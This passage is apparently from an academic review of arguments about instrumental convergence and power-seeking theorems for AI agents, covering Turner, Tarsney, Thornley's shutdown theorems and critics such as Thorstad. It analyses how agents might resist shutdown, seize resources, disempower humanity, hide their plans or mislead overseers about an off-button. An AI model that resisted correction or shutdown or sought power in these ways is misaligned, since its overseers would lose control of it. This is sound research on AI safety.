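A commenter on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that his main result compares whole plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about the first steps of good plans. In the commenter's example, an agent can either make a million small changes to the world or use its first move to acquire technology that makes every later change ten times larger. The agent might be equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, even if nearly all the best plans begin with the technology.

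A smaller version shows how both could be true. Suppose an agent has ten moves to turn a dial that starts at zero, and is equally likely to want the dial as high as possible or as low as possible. Each move turns the dial by 1, but if the agent uses its first move to build a machine, each later move turns it by 10. For any two plans that leave the dial in different places, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. But its best plan always begins with building the machine, which lets it reach 90 or −90 instead of 10 or −10.

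Gallow replied that he didn't know what random desires would favour in the commenter's example. Gaining power early may make more plans possible, but those plans may also leave more to chance.

The disagreement seems to be about what random desires are like. In the dial example, an agent that prefers 10 to 0 also prefers 90 to 10. In Gallow's model, how much the agent values 10 is independent of how much it values 90, and it may also care how it got there. A stronger tool is then no better than a weaker one unless it gives the agent more plans to choose from.

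Many human goals are more like the dial. Someone who wants a cleaner river usually wants it cleaner still, up to a point. So Gallow's result doesn't show that agents with goals like these would ignore resources, only that the case for resource-seeking has to assume something about their goals. Bales and colleagues apply their point about the goals of actual systems to Gallow too, because he assumes random goals.

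### Extreme and moderate resources

An agent that wanted the dial at exactly 3 would have no use for the machine. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin uses goals like this to question Bostrom's claim that most agents would have reason to gather resources without limit.

Sharadin argues that an action can make success more likely only in comparison with some alternative. He imagines a man called Brett who will do better at almost any goal by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This is a reason to fear Brett only if he is likely to face a choice between just those two meals.

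Likewise, almost any agent would do better with extreme resources than with none. But this is dangerous only if the agent can't get a moderate amount, and Sharadin suggests that people could make sure it does by paying every AI a basic income. An agent is more worrying if it does better with extreme resources than with moderate ones, but for many goals the extra resources wouldn't help. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum, for example, is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

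One reply is that most of a superintelligence's likely goals may require extreme resources. Sharadin answers that nobody has given a reason to believe this. He adds that Bostrom's argument was supposed to hold whatever the agent wants, so it can't rely on an assumption about likely goals.

This is a good answer to the general thesis, but it doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser, which always does better with more resources. It may also make small goals look safer than they are, because an agent with a small goal could still want extra resources to guard against unlikely failures.

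### An AI that couldn't control its helpers

Thompson set aside Gans's argument that a paperclip AI might hold back. That argument starts from a "jungle" model of the economy, in which stronger agents take things from weaker ones. In this model, an AI has to spend resources to become powerful, just as it does to become better at making paperclips.

Gans assumes that an AI improves itself by writing and switching on a new AI. If the new AI specialises in gaining power, it will be stronger than its parent, which may not be able to control it. The parent then has the same problem with its creation that humans have with theirs. A clever paperclip AI would foresee this and never switch the new AI on, so people wouldn't have to worry about the paperclip AI gaining power.

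How much this would deter the AI depends on what it stands to gain. Suppose it can make a million clips with the resources its makers gave it, and a billion if a helper seizes more. If the helper turns on it, it makes none. With a chance p of betrayal, creating the helper is better when

(1 − p) × 1,000,000,000 > 1,000,000,

that is, when p is below 99.9 per cent. A maximiser would therefore accept a very high risk of betrayal, unless it could lower the risk by waiting. An AI that wanted only a million clips would have no reason to take any risk at all. So Gans's argument offers the least protection against the agent he wrote it about.

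Gans grants that the argument fails if an AI can improve without creating a new AI, or can solve the control problem with complete confidence. An AI might also gain power by less risky means, such as buying land or running more copies of itself with the same goal. He thinks the greater danger is that a person will deliberately build an AI whose goal is power.

### Whether the agent would keep its goal

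An agent has less reason to gather resources for the distant future if it might abandon the goal they would serve. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because this helps it achieve them. They distinguish taking suitable means to one's ends from choosing those ends for good reasons, and point out that the instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has, because by the time it stops taking those means, it no longer has the goal.

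A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* tests the timing argument on a version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. According to the argument, she can ignore the button without being irrational, because she paints on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue then, and keeping the goal is necessary for getting it.

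The critic seems right about agents that use their present goal to judge the whole future. Suppose an AI makes ten paperclips a day and has ten days left. If it keeps its goal, it will make 100 clips. If it switches to baking cakes after the first day, it will make only 10 clips. An AI that counts clips over all ten days will therefore keep its goal. An AI that judges each day by the goal it has on that day might be equally satisfied with cakes, but another participant points out that it would want to give itself very easy goals immediately. The paperclip maximiser counts clips over the whole future, so it would press Marian's button.

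Southan finds it plausible that people will build AIs that hold on to their goals, partly because humans are roughly like that. He denies only that instrumental rationality by itself would make every possible superintelligence hold on to its goals. Even if he is right, an AI that happens to care about the long-term future would still have a use for resources.

### Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a case for danger that doesn't require random goals. In Thorstad's summary, it has six premises about what will happen by 2070:

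1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects.

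In his own version, Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the six probabilities to get the probability of catastrophe. If each were 70 per cent, the result would be about 12 per cent. According to Bales and colleagues, Carlsmith puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 per cent.

The argument has two advantages over Bostrom's general thesis. First, it explains that people might build agents with goals because systems that pursue goals competently are useful for complicated tasks. Bales and colleagues add that training might produce such systems even if nobody intended it, though the researcher Eric Drexler thinks people can build advanced AI without goals of this kind. Second, Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some misaligned systems seek power. Thorstad's third claim is about a wide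 range of agents, but one system that succeeded in seizing power would be enough for a disaster.

Defenders of instrumental convergence can also answer the billionaire example by arguing that resources become easier to get as an agent becomes more capable. Suppose an AI wants to prove as many theorems as possible in ten years and can prove 100 a year. New computers would double its speed, but it can't prove anything while it builds them. If building them takes six years, it will prove 800 theorems instead of 1,000, so it shouldn't build them. If a more capable version can build them in a month, it will prove nearly 2,000. The AI should build the computers whenever it can finish in less than five years.

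Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low assumes something about the agent's desires. An AI that loves calculating digits of pi might hate to take even a short break. That is possible, but the theorem-proving AI measures its costs in lost theorems, and greater ability lowers those costs without changing what it wants. The defence is therefore convincing for agents with large, long-term goals, but not for the milk delivery, where extra resources bring no benefit however easily the AI can get them.

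### How misaligned the agent would have to be

The fact that an AI might seize power with little risk or effort doesn't fully answer Thorstad's bank example, because he would refuse to rob the bank even if he knew he would get away with it. An AI that wanted to prove theorems but also cared about people might likewise refuse to seize power that it could easily take.

Let g be the extra value the agent expects from its other goals if it takes over, and let d be how bad it thinks humanity's disempowerment would be. An agent that is sure of success takes over only if g is greater than d. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that could make g greater than d. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives disempowerment much less weight than it should, so d is too small. In "rapid swamping", the agent values some other goal so strongly that an achievable amount of it outweighs even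 a large d.

A paperclip maximiser is the extreme case of underweighting, because it gives humans no weight (d = 0). But an agent could give humans a great deal of weight and still be dangerous. Suppose it values each paperclip at 1 and considers humanity's disempowerment as bad as losing 10²⁰ clips. At a gram each, a millionth of the Earth's mass would make about 6 × 10²¹ clips, 60 times the number needed to outweigh its concern for humans. If it instead stopped caring about further clips after the first 10¹⁹, no amount of matter would outweigh that concern.

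Thorstad points out that an AI could be slightly misaligned without being dangerous, for instance if it valued people drinking green tea a little too much. He is right that Carlsmith's conclusion requires much worse misalignment. Still, the mistake that causes it need not look large to the designers. They might give human control what seems like an enormous weight but forget to cap the value of something else.

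Training can give AI systems unintended goals, at least in simple settings. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Bales and colleagues describe a similar system that learned to collect shields against monsters and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. The last two systems kept gathering something after it stopped being useful, so training might produce resource-seeking even where instrumental reasoning would not.

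Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that none was nearly misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe. He expects broad training to make such mistakes rarer, because language models already understand a lot about morality. He asked one of them, GPT-4o, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, and that its aim would be to save lives and end suffering.

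Thorstad is right about the simple systems, but his exchange with GPT-4o is weak evidence about more capable agents. Even a paperclip maximiser would understand that people don't want tumours. He observes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to reveal its plans, so such a system might have given him the same answer.

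## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Bostrom and Omohundro argued for instrumental convergence in words, and critics have mostly answered with examples such as bank robberies and sticks of gum. Some researchers have built mathematical models of agents and proved theorems about when those agents would take resources, avoid shutdown or gain power. Critics such as Thorstad accept the proofs but doubt that we can learn much from them about the AI systems people worry about.

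### An agent that is indifferent to one region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled an agent much like the paperclip maximiser. Their universe is divided into regions, each of which can be in various states. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. The resources could be energy, matter or machines, and some actions are possible only with enough of them. The agent picks the plan that maximises the total value it places on the regions' final states. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's states equally.

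If humans live in a region to which the agent is indifferent, it will act there only to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything the agent puts in and yields something extra, as a solar panel eventually repays the energy that went into making it. They prove three theorems:

1. If a cheap lunch needs only resources that the agent's best plan leaves idle, the agent loses nothing by taking it, so at least one of its best plans draws resources from the region.
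2. If the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, all its best plans draw resources from the region.
3. If the agent does care about the region, the second result still holds as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in the region.

They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit gives the agent one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but it may care more about some regions than others.

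Suppose the agent's own region starts as 0000 and the human region as 1111. If the agent leaves the humans alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to turn the other two into 1s, so it ends up with two 1s. If it burns all four human bits, it can turn all four of its own into 1s. An indifferent agent therefore burns the whole human region.

Now suppose the agent values each 1 in the human region at w, and each 1 in its own region at 1. Leaving the humans alone is worth 2 + 4w, and burning their region is worth 4, so the agent burns it whenever w is less than ½.

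A higher w protects these humans only because they and the agent both value 1s. If people wanted their region to read 1010, an agent that valued 1s there would either burn the zeros for energy or turn them into 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent is unlikely to leave the human region as people want it, whether or not it cares what happens there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already agrees with Omohundro. But the theorems make clear that anyone arguing that an indifferent agent would leave the Earth alone has to show either that taking the Earth's resources would use up more than it yields or that the agent would get more by trading. The theorems can't settle whether either is true, which depends on estimates like those of Soares and Christiano.

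Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the indifferent case plausible but unsurprising. He compares it to his own indifference to coffee beans, which he grinds to powder every morning. He objects more strongly to the use of the third theorem, because the model gives no reason to expect a low w. Designers would presumably set it high, so the agent would move resources into the human region. They could also multiply the value of each act by the probability that humans would judge it not to be catastrophic.

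For a paperclip maximiser, w is zero by definition, so Thorstad's objection doesn't make it any safer. He is right that the theorem gives no reason to expect real designers to choose a low weight, though a high weight would help only if the agent valued what people value. Multiplying an act's value by the probability that people wouldn't condemn it may not be enough either. At a probability of 1 per cent, an act worth 1,000 would count for only 10, but an act worth a million would still count for 10,000. Thorstad's other suggestion, to rule out every act whose probability falls below some threshold, would avoid this problem if the agent estimated the probabilities honestly.

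### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wanted a result about agents in general, including those whose goals nobody knows. They used a standard model from reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and at each step the agent's action determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy brings the highest possible total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

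They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions, if it always acted optimally. In symbols,

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where γ is the discount factor, V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. They subtract R(s) because the agent can no longer do anything about the state it is already in. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

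Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in permanent shutdown has only one possible future, so its power is ½, the average of one random number. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there will pick the better one, so its power is ⅔, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With n states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1), or 0.9 for nine states.

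These figures depend on how likely each reward function is. If the only possible reward were for being in shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore look for results that hold for "most" reward functions. They take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. In their sense, "most" reward functions favour an action if at least as many versions favour it as favour its rival, whichever reward function they started with.

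The power-seeking theorems prove that if the futures one action leaves open include a copy of the futures another action leaves open, at least as many reward functions favour the first action as the second. Suppose that going left leads to one room and going right leads to two rooms just like it. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the left room's reward with that of one of the right rooms makes right better. Each reward function that favours left is therefore paired with a different one that favours right, so at least as many favour right as left.

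A toy case shows how this applies to shutdown. Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and it can end up in ten places, one of which is shutdown. If we assign ten different rewards to these places in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in one tenth of the assignments. The agent should avoid shutdown in the other nine tenths.

Turner and colleagues prove only that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the shuffled reward functions in such cases. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli improved on this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In a small example where shutdown has three alternatives, they show that avoiding it is best for at least three-quarters of the shuffled reward functions. They add that dying immediately would be best for Pac-Man under perhaps only one in a million reward functions, because staying alive lets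 the player reach so many other situations.

The theorem about shutdown concerns where an agent ends up, and doesn't imply that the agent will gain as much power as possible on the way. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with a power of ¾ and another to a state with ⅔, but the second move is more likely to be the best one. Going to a state with more options can be a detour for an agent that can reach what it wants more directly.

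The paper also doesn't prove that agents would take resources from humans. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they write that they don't yet understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else. Thorstad points out that power in their sense is just a good position from which to pursue one's goals, so even an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it.

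### Dreamland

Thorstad argues that the shutdown result depends on treating shutdown as a single state. He imagines adding a place called Dreamland, which the agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland contains many states, and the agent can move freely between any two of them. In each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep.

Suppose Dreamland has 90 states, which brings the toy case to 100 outcomes, each equally likely to have the highest reward.

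| Where the best outcome is | Without Dreamland | With Dreamland |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 10% | 1% |
| One of the nine other outcomes | 90% | 9% |
| Dreamland | – | 90% |

The reasoning meant to show that most agents would resist shutdown also implies that most agents would now go off to count sheep for ever. Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two replies. They could accept the conclusion, but then people could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sensible agent would see hardly any difference between counting sheep in one state and in another. Thorstad finds this reply attractive, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. If defenders treat 90 kinds of sheep-counting as one outcome, they have to explain why the nine alternatives to shutdown are separate outcomes.

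The one-in-ten figure comes entirely from how the modeller divides up the world, and the model provides no right way to do that. This is a strong objection to drawing percentages from the theorems.

Dreamland doesn't make a paperclip maximiser any more likely to accept shutdown. It contains no paperclips, so all 90 of its states are equally bad for the maximiser. Shutdown is just as bad, unless somebody else would then make clips. The maximiser will choose whichever of the nine other outcomes contains the most clips, however many dreams are added, so counting outcomes is unnecessary when we know what an agent wants.

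### What a trained agent wants

Shuffling rewards is one way to treat goals as random. Another is to imagine an agent whose desires are chosen at random, as Gallow does with Sia. Treating goals as random is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about an agent, but people usually know something about an agent they have trained.

Thorstad illustrates the problem with his own values. He could help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If someone swapped those numbers, he would rob her. If he could also blackmail her, at −150, or murder her, at −500, then 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values would make a crime his best option. But he would be no more likely to hurt her, because his values came from his upbringing and moral understanding, and the extra options don't change either.

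Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that some shuffled reward functions are more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good one, but add that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage a bad kind of power-seeking.

Thorstad's example shows that a count of possible goals is weak evidence about a trained agent. It doesn't show that training will succeed, because it assumes the agent has learned good values, and whether AI will do so is the point in dispute. If training went wrong in some unknown way, the count might again be a reasonable starting point, though training errors are probably not random either. For instance, the AI that learned to collect keys acquired that unintended goal because collecting keys had been useful in training.

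### Turner's second thoughts

While Turner was developing his power-seeking theorems, another researcher objected that optimal policies have little to do with real agents, because in anything like the real world the optimal policy would be impossibly complicated and finding it would take unlimited computing power. Turner defended his approach as a useful simplification. He later wrote that the critic had been right, and that not listening had been a serious error that made his work much less useful.

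He now also thinks that the first paper misdescribes reward by treating a reward function as the agent's goal. In training, reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, and the resulting agent may have a different goal or no long-range goals at all. Counting reward functions therefore doesn't even count the goals that training might produce.

Turner prefers the second paper because its theorems don't require the agent to find the best policy. They cover any decision process that people could redirect by changing its goal, including one that considers a few random plans and takes the best. In the toy case, suppose an agent looks at only three of the ten outcomes, chosen at random, and picks its favourite. It still ends up in shutdown one time in ten, because no outcome has an advantage over any other. An agent that chose blindly would end up there just as often.

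The assumption that agents choose optimally therefore matters less than it first appears, at least in the simplest cases. The one-in-ten figure comes from treating all outcomes alike and doesn't depend on the agent's ability. Ability matters when shutdown is hard to avoid, because a weak agent that wants to stay on might not find a way, while a superintelligence probably would.

Turner still thinks his theorems are informative about agents that actually choose plans by how much of something, such as diamonds or paperclips, the plans will lead to. He therefore considers the theorems better suited to the imagined maximiser than to an AI whose only connection with a goal is the reward it received in training.

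### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks there is some truth in the claim that most agents would seek power, and he tries to prove it with fewer assumptions. He leaves out rewards and models the agent's situation as a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. Each plan the agent could follow gives every outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger range of lotteries.

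He also uses random goals, but he assumes only that no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, that no pattern of preferences is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then asks how such an agent would choose between two options, A and B, if A gives it more power. The agent could be at least as likely to choose A as B (weak convergence), more likely to choose A (strict convergence), or certain to choose A (absolute convergence).

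Tarsney defines four ways in which A could give more power, and proves a different result for each.

| How A gives more power than B | What he proves |
|---|---|
| A offers all of B's lotteries and some others | Strict convergence |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute convergence |
| A offers all of B's lotteries and some others, once the outcomes are relabelled | Weak convergence |
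| A extends B's range in every direction, once the outcomes are relabelled | Strict convergence |

An example of the first kind is a choice between two shops. Shop A sells cakes, clips and books, while shop B sells only cakes and clips. An agent that likes books best goes to A. Any other agent can get its favourite at either shop, so it tosses a coin. Across all possible rankings of the three goods without ties, agents go to A two times in three.

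For the second kind, suppose that at B the agent can choose any one of the three goods, and has a 50 per cent chance of getting it and a 25 per cent chance of getting each of the others. At A, those chances are 80 per cent and 10 per cent. Any agent that prefers some of the goods to others goes to A. Tarsney thinks money, energy or computing power might bring this kind of power, because they can help with almost any goal.

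An agent may even take risks to get this kind of power. If it wants only clips, A is worth 0.8 to it and B is worth 0.5. Suppose it might lose everything on the way to A, with probability p. It should still set out for A if (1 − p) × 0.8 is more than 0.5, so it would accept any risk below 37.5 per cent.

In the last two rows of the table, the options can lead to different outcomes, as in Turner's count. In one of Tarsney's examples, A is a choice between two outcomes and B is a coin toss between two others. A random agent is more likely to choose A, but it will choose B if it prefers both of B's outcomes to both of A's.

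In the third row, having more lotteries may not make an option more popular. Tarsney compares a single lottery that makes the first outcome more likely than the second with a choice of two lotteries that both make the second more likely than the first. All three lotteries give a third outcome the same chance. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second takes the single lottery, even though the other option offers more choice. Half of all random agents have that preference, so neither option is more popular.

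### Options that power cannot rank

In most real choices, each option gives the agent some abilities and takes away others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

His proof uses two kinds of power: to avoid one bad outcome and to promote one good outcome. Suppose an agent has two options and there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving the others at 1 in 12 each. Which option is better depends on how easily the agent is pleased.

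| Agent | Value of ruling one out | Value of promoting one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent wants to avoid the one disaster, while the agent that is hard to please wants the best chance of its one success. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't predict which option a random agent will probably choose.

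A paperclip maximiser is very hard to please, because converting whole galaxies into clips would produce so many that nearly every other future is close to worthless by comparison. It would therefore value the power to bring that future about. AI developers would presumably prefer an agent that is easy to please, though even that agent would want enough power to rule out the one outcome it considers bad.

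### When near-absolute power is within reach

The problem of ranking options largely disappears if one of them offers absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other option can be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, because absolute power lets it bring about the outcome it likes best. Nobody is likely ever to have absolute power, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

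How much an agent would risk to gain power still depends on its goals. Suppose each agent in the table must choose between the second option and trying to seize absolute power. The second option is worth 0.92 to the easily pleased agent and 0.25 to the hard-to-please one. For both, the attempt is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The hard-to-please agent should therefore try if its chance of success is above 25 per cent, and the easily pleased agent only if its chance is above about 92 per cent.

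Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about superhuman agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about agents among many others of similar strength. In today's world, seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life. This fits Thorstad's observation that very few people try to rule the world, but it doesn't imply that a superintelligence wouldn't try. Even an agent that could gain near-absolute power may not seek it if it is already satisfied or would dislike what taking over would require.

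### Costs and other people's power

All these results are strongest when gaining power doesn't take away anything the agent wants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that extra resources can never make the agent worse off. In their model only the final state matters, so the agent loses nothing by spending a long time gathering resources. Tarsney argues that survival gives an agent more power than destruction because a surviving agent can choose to do nothing, and so can still get whatever would have happened without it. He acknowledges that this too is an idealisation, because a surviving agent might use up fuel or attract enemies. His argument that agents would seek information assumes that the agent gives up nothing to get it.

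Gallow's milk-fetching AI most wants milk right away, and gathering resources rules that out, so neither of Tarsney's first two definitions of power would apply. This complication hardly affects a paperclip maximiser, which would lose very little by waiting a month.

An agent might also dislike the act of seeking power, as Thorstad would dislike robbing a bank. Tarsney accepts that no goal could then be absolutely convergent, since a strong enough dislike could outweigh any advantage. He suggests that the weaker results might still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it. That is reasonable if we know nothing about the agent, but AI developers could train their systems to dislike seeking power.

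Finally, one agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't give way, because one person can then be sure of an outcome only if nobody else can prevent it. A paperclip maximiser that wanted to use the whole Earth would face this conflict, since people would try to stop it.

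## When an agent has reason to prevent its own shutdown

The AI researcher Stuart Russell explained why an AI might resist shutdown: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that only wants to fetch coffee doesn't care about living for its own sake, but it has a reason to stay on until it has delivered the coffee, because otherwise the coffee won't arrive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses the remark to answer people who think an AI would resist shutdown only if someone had programmed it to protect itself.

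### What staying on is worth

Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to make 1,000 clips if it stays on and none if people switch it off, and it puts the chance of a shutdown at 10 per cent. Its expected total is 900 clips. Removing the risk would raise this to 1,000, so the agent would give up to 100 clips to remove it. If it could only cut the risk to 4 per cent, it would give up at most 60.

The limit rises with the number of clips at stake. An agent that hoped to make 10²⁰ clips would give up to 10¹⁹ of them to remove the same 10 per cent risk.

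The limit also depends on what would happen after a shutdown. If people would replace the agent with a machine that made 950 clips, a shutdown would lose only 50, and the agent would give up at most 5 clips to avoid a 10 per cent chance of it. If the replacement would make 1,200 clips, the agent would want people to switch it off and would give up up to 180 clips to make sure they did.

### Why Tarsney and Gallow differ about survival

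Tarsney and Gallow both ask what an agent with random goals would do, but they seem to disagree about survival. Tarsney ranks survival above death for such an agent, because a living agent could always do nothing. Gallow thinks we should give no better than even odds that such an agent will protect its own life.

They differ partly over what counts as the same outcome. In Tarsney's model, an agent can reach the same outcome alive or dead. Suppose a valley will stay a forest if people shut the agent down. If the agent stays on, it can leave the forest alone or build a city there. An agent that prefers the city stays on. One that prefers the forest can get it either way, so the agent chooses at random. If half of all agents have each preference, three-quarters stay on, and none has a reason to prefer shutdown.

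Gallow allows agents to care about how an outcome came about, including their own part in it. A forest with the agent switched off and a forest with the agent standing idle are then different outcomes, and the agent may prefer one to the other. Suppose there are three outcomes with independent random values, one in which the agent is shut down and two it can choose between if it stays on. Two-thirds of agents would then stay on, because staying on gives them two of the three outcomes to choose from. But the other third would prefer shutdown and give something up to get it. If staying on led to only one outcome, half of agents would prefer shutdown.

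The other difference is what an agent must risk or give up to survive. Tarsney's comparison assumes it gives up nothing. Gallow looks at whole courses of action, some of which risk death in return for something else. In one of his examples, an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. This gives eleven possible plans, ten of which begin with roulette. An agent that is equally likely to favour any of the plans will therefore probably play, although playing all ten rounds would kill it 84 per cent of the time. Tarsney's ranking doesn't cover this choice, because each option rules out something the other allows.

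So the two results are compatible, and Tarsney's fits the paperclip maximiser better. The maximiser values only clips, so it is indifferent between two futures with the same number of them, whether or not it is running. His assumption that an idle agent changes nothing is more doubtful because, for example, people might not build a better machine while the old one was still running. But the old one could then switch itself off, so it would usually lose little by staying on at first.

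Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming random goals. For any goal that requires the agent to keep running for some time, stopping the agent early makes success less likely. Clark concedes that this shows the agent has an incentive but not how strong it is, so we can't predict what the agent will do from this alone.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks how to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley wanted to know which features of an agent make it resist shutdown, so that designers could look for one to remove.

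His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The chance of a press might be 10 per cent if it leaves the button alone, 2 per cent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it predicts will happen without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it predicts will happen after one.

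The theorem doesn't require the agent to maximise expected utility. It has six main assumptions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes that into account now.
- It doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about the results.
- It doesn't mind how probability is divided between outcomes it likes equally.
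- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a better chance of whatever it prefers.

The last assumption matters most, because interfering with the button shifts probability from the outcome the agent likes less to the one it likes more. Thornley also assumes at this stage that interfering doesn't use up anything the agent wants.

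An agent with no preference between the two outcomes might leave the button alone. Thornley's second theorem shows why a useful agent would rarely be in that position if, for any two options, it either preferred one or liked them exactly equally. He imagines an agent that always wants to discover more facts. It could discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, which makes 36 pairs of a short life and a long life. If it likes a short life with 3 facts exactly as much as a long life with 2, it must prefer that short life to a long one with 1. Each short life can therefore be liked exactly as much as at most one long life, so the agent lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason to influence the button.

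The third theorem covers cases where interfering with shutdown uses up resources. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today would give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown tomorrow, if that let it discover the 101. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. Designers could make it impatient, but an agent that cared only about the next moment would be of little use.

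Designers could also try to remove the third assumption by training the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that they could rely on this. An agent trained not to block the button might still mislead people about whether to press it, build a decoy or make copies of itself that ignore the button. The dislike might also be too weak. If interfering seemed as bad to the agent as losing 500 clips, it would leave the button alone when it faced a 10 per cent risk of losing 1,000 clips, but would interfere to avoid the same risk of losing a million.

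### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

Thornley favours building an agent that can't rank every pair of options. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither after the law firm offers another £100 a year. If they had liked the two careers exactly equally, the extra £100 would have made them prefer law. Thornley's proposed agent would have preferences only between lives of the same length. It would rather discover 5 facts than 4 whether its life was short or long, but it would have no preference between any short life and any long one.

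*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes experiments in which Cullen, Thornley and others trained simple agents along these lines. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could press a button that made the game longer. The training rewarded them for choosing each game length equally often, and for collecting as many coins as they could in the length they chose. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

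Thorstad objects that such agents perform worse. Suppose a short game allows the agent to collect 1 coin and a long game allows 99. An agent that wants only coins always lengthens the game and gets 99. The trained agent lengthens it half the time and averages 50. Thorstad compares the trained agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not paying their taxes. That person ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores its own power to lengthen the game. He notes that the agent's designers know about this problem.

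If the agent could run for two possible lengths of time, it still gets at least half of what it could have had, but with ten possible lengths it might get only a tenth. This loss arises only when the agent can affect how long it runs, so it would matter less if people decided the length. A designer who feared a catastrophe might well accept the loss. Thorstad mainly objects that nobody has shown the danger to be large enough to justify the loss.

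### What changes when someone asks

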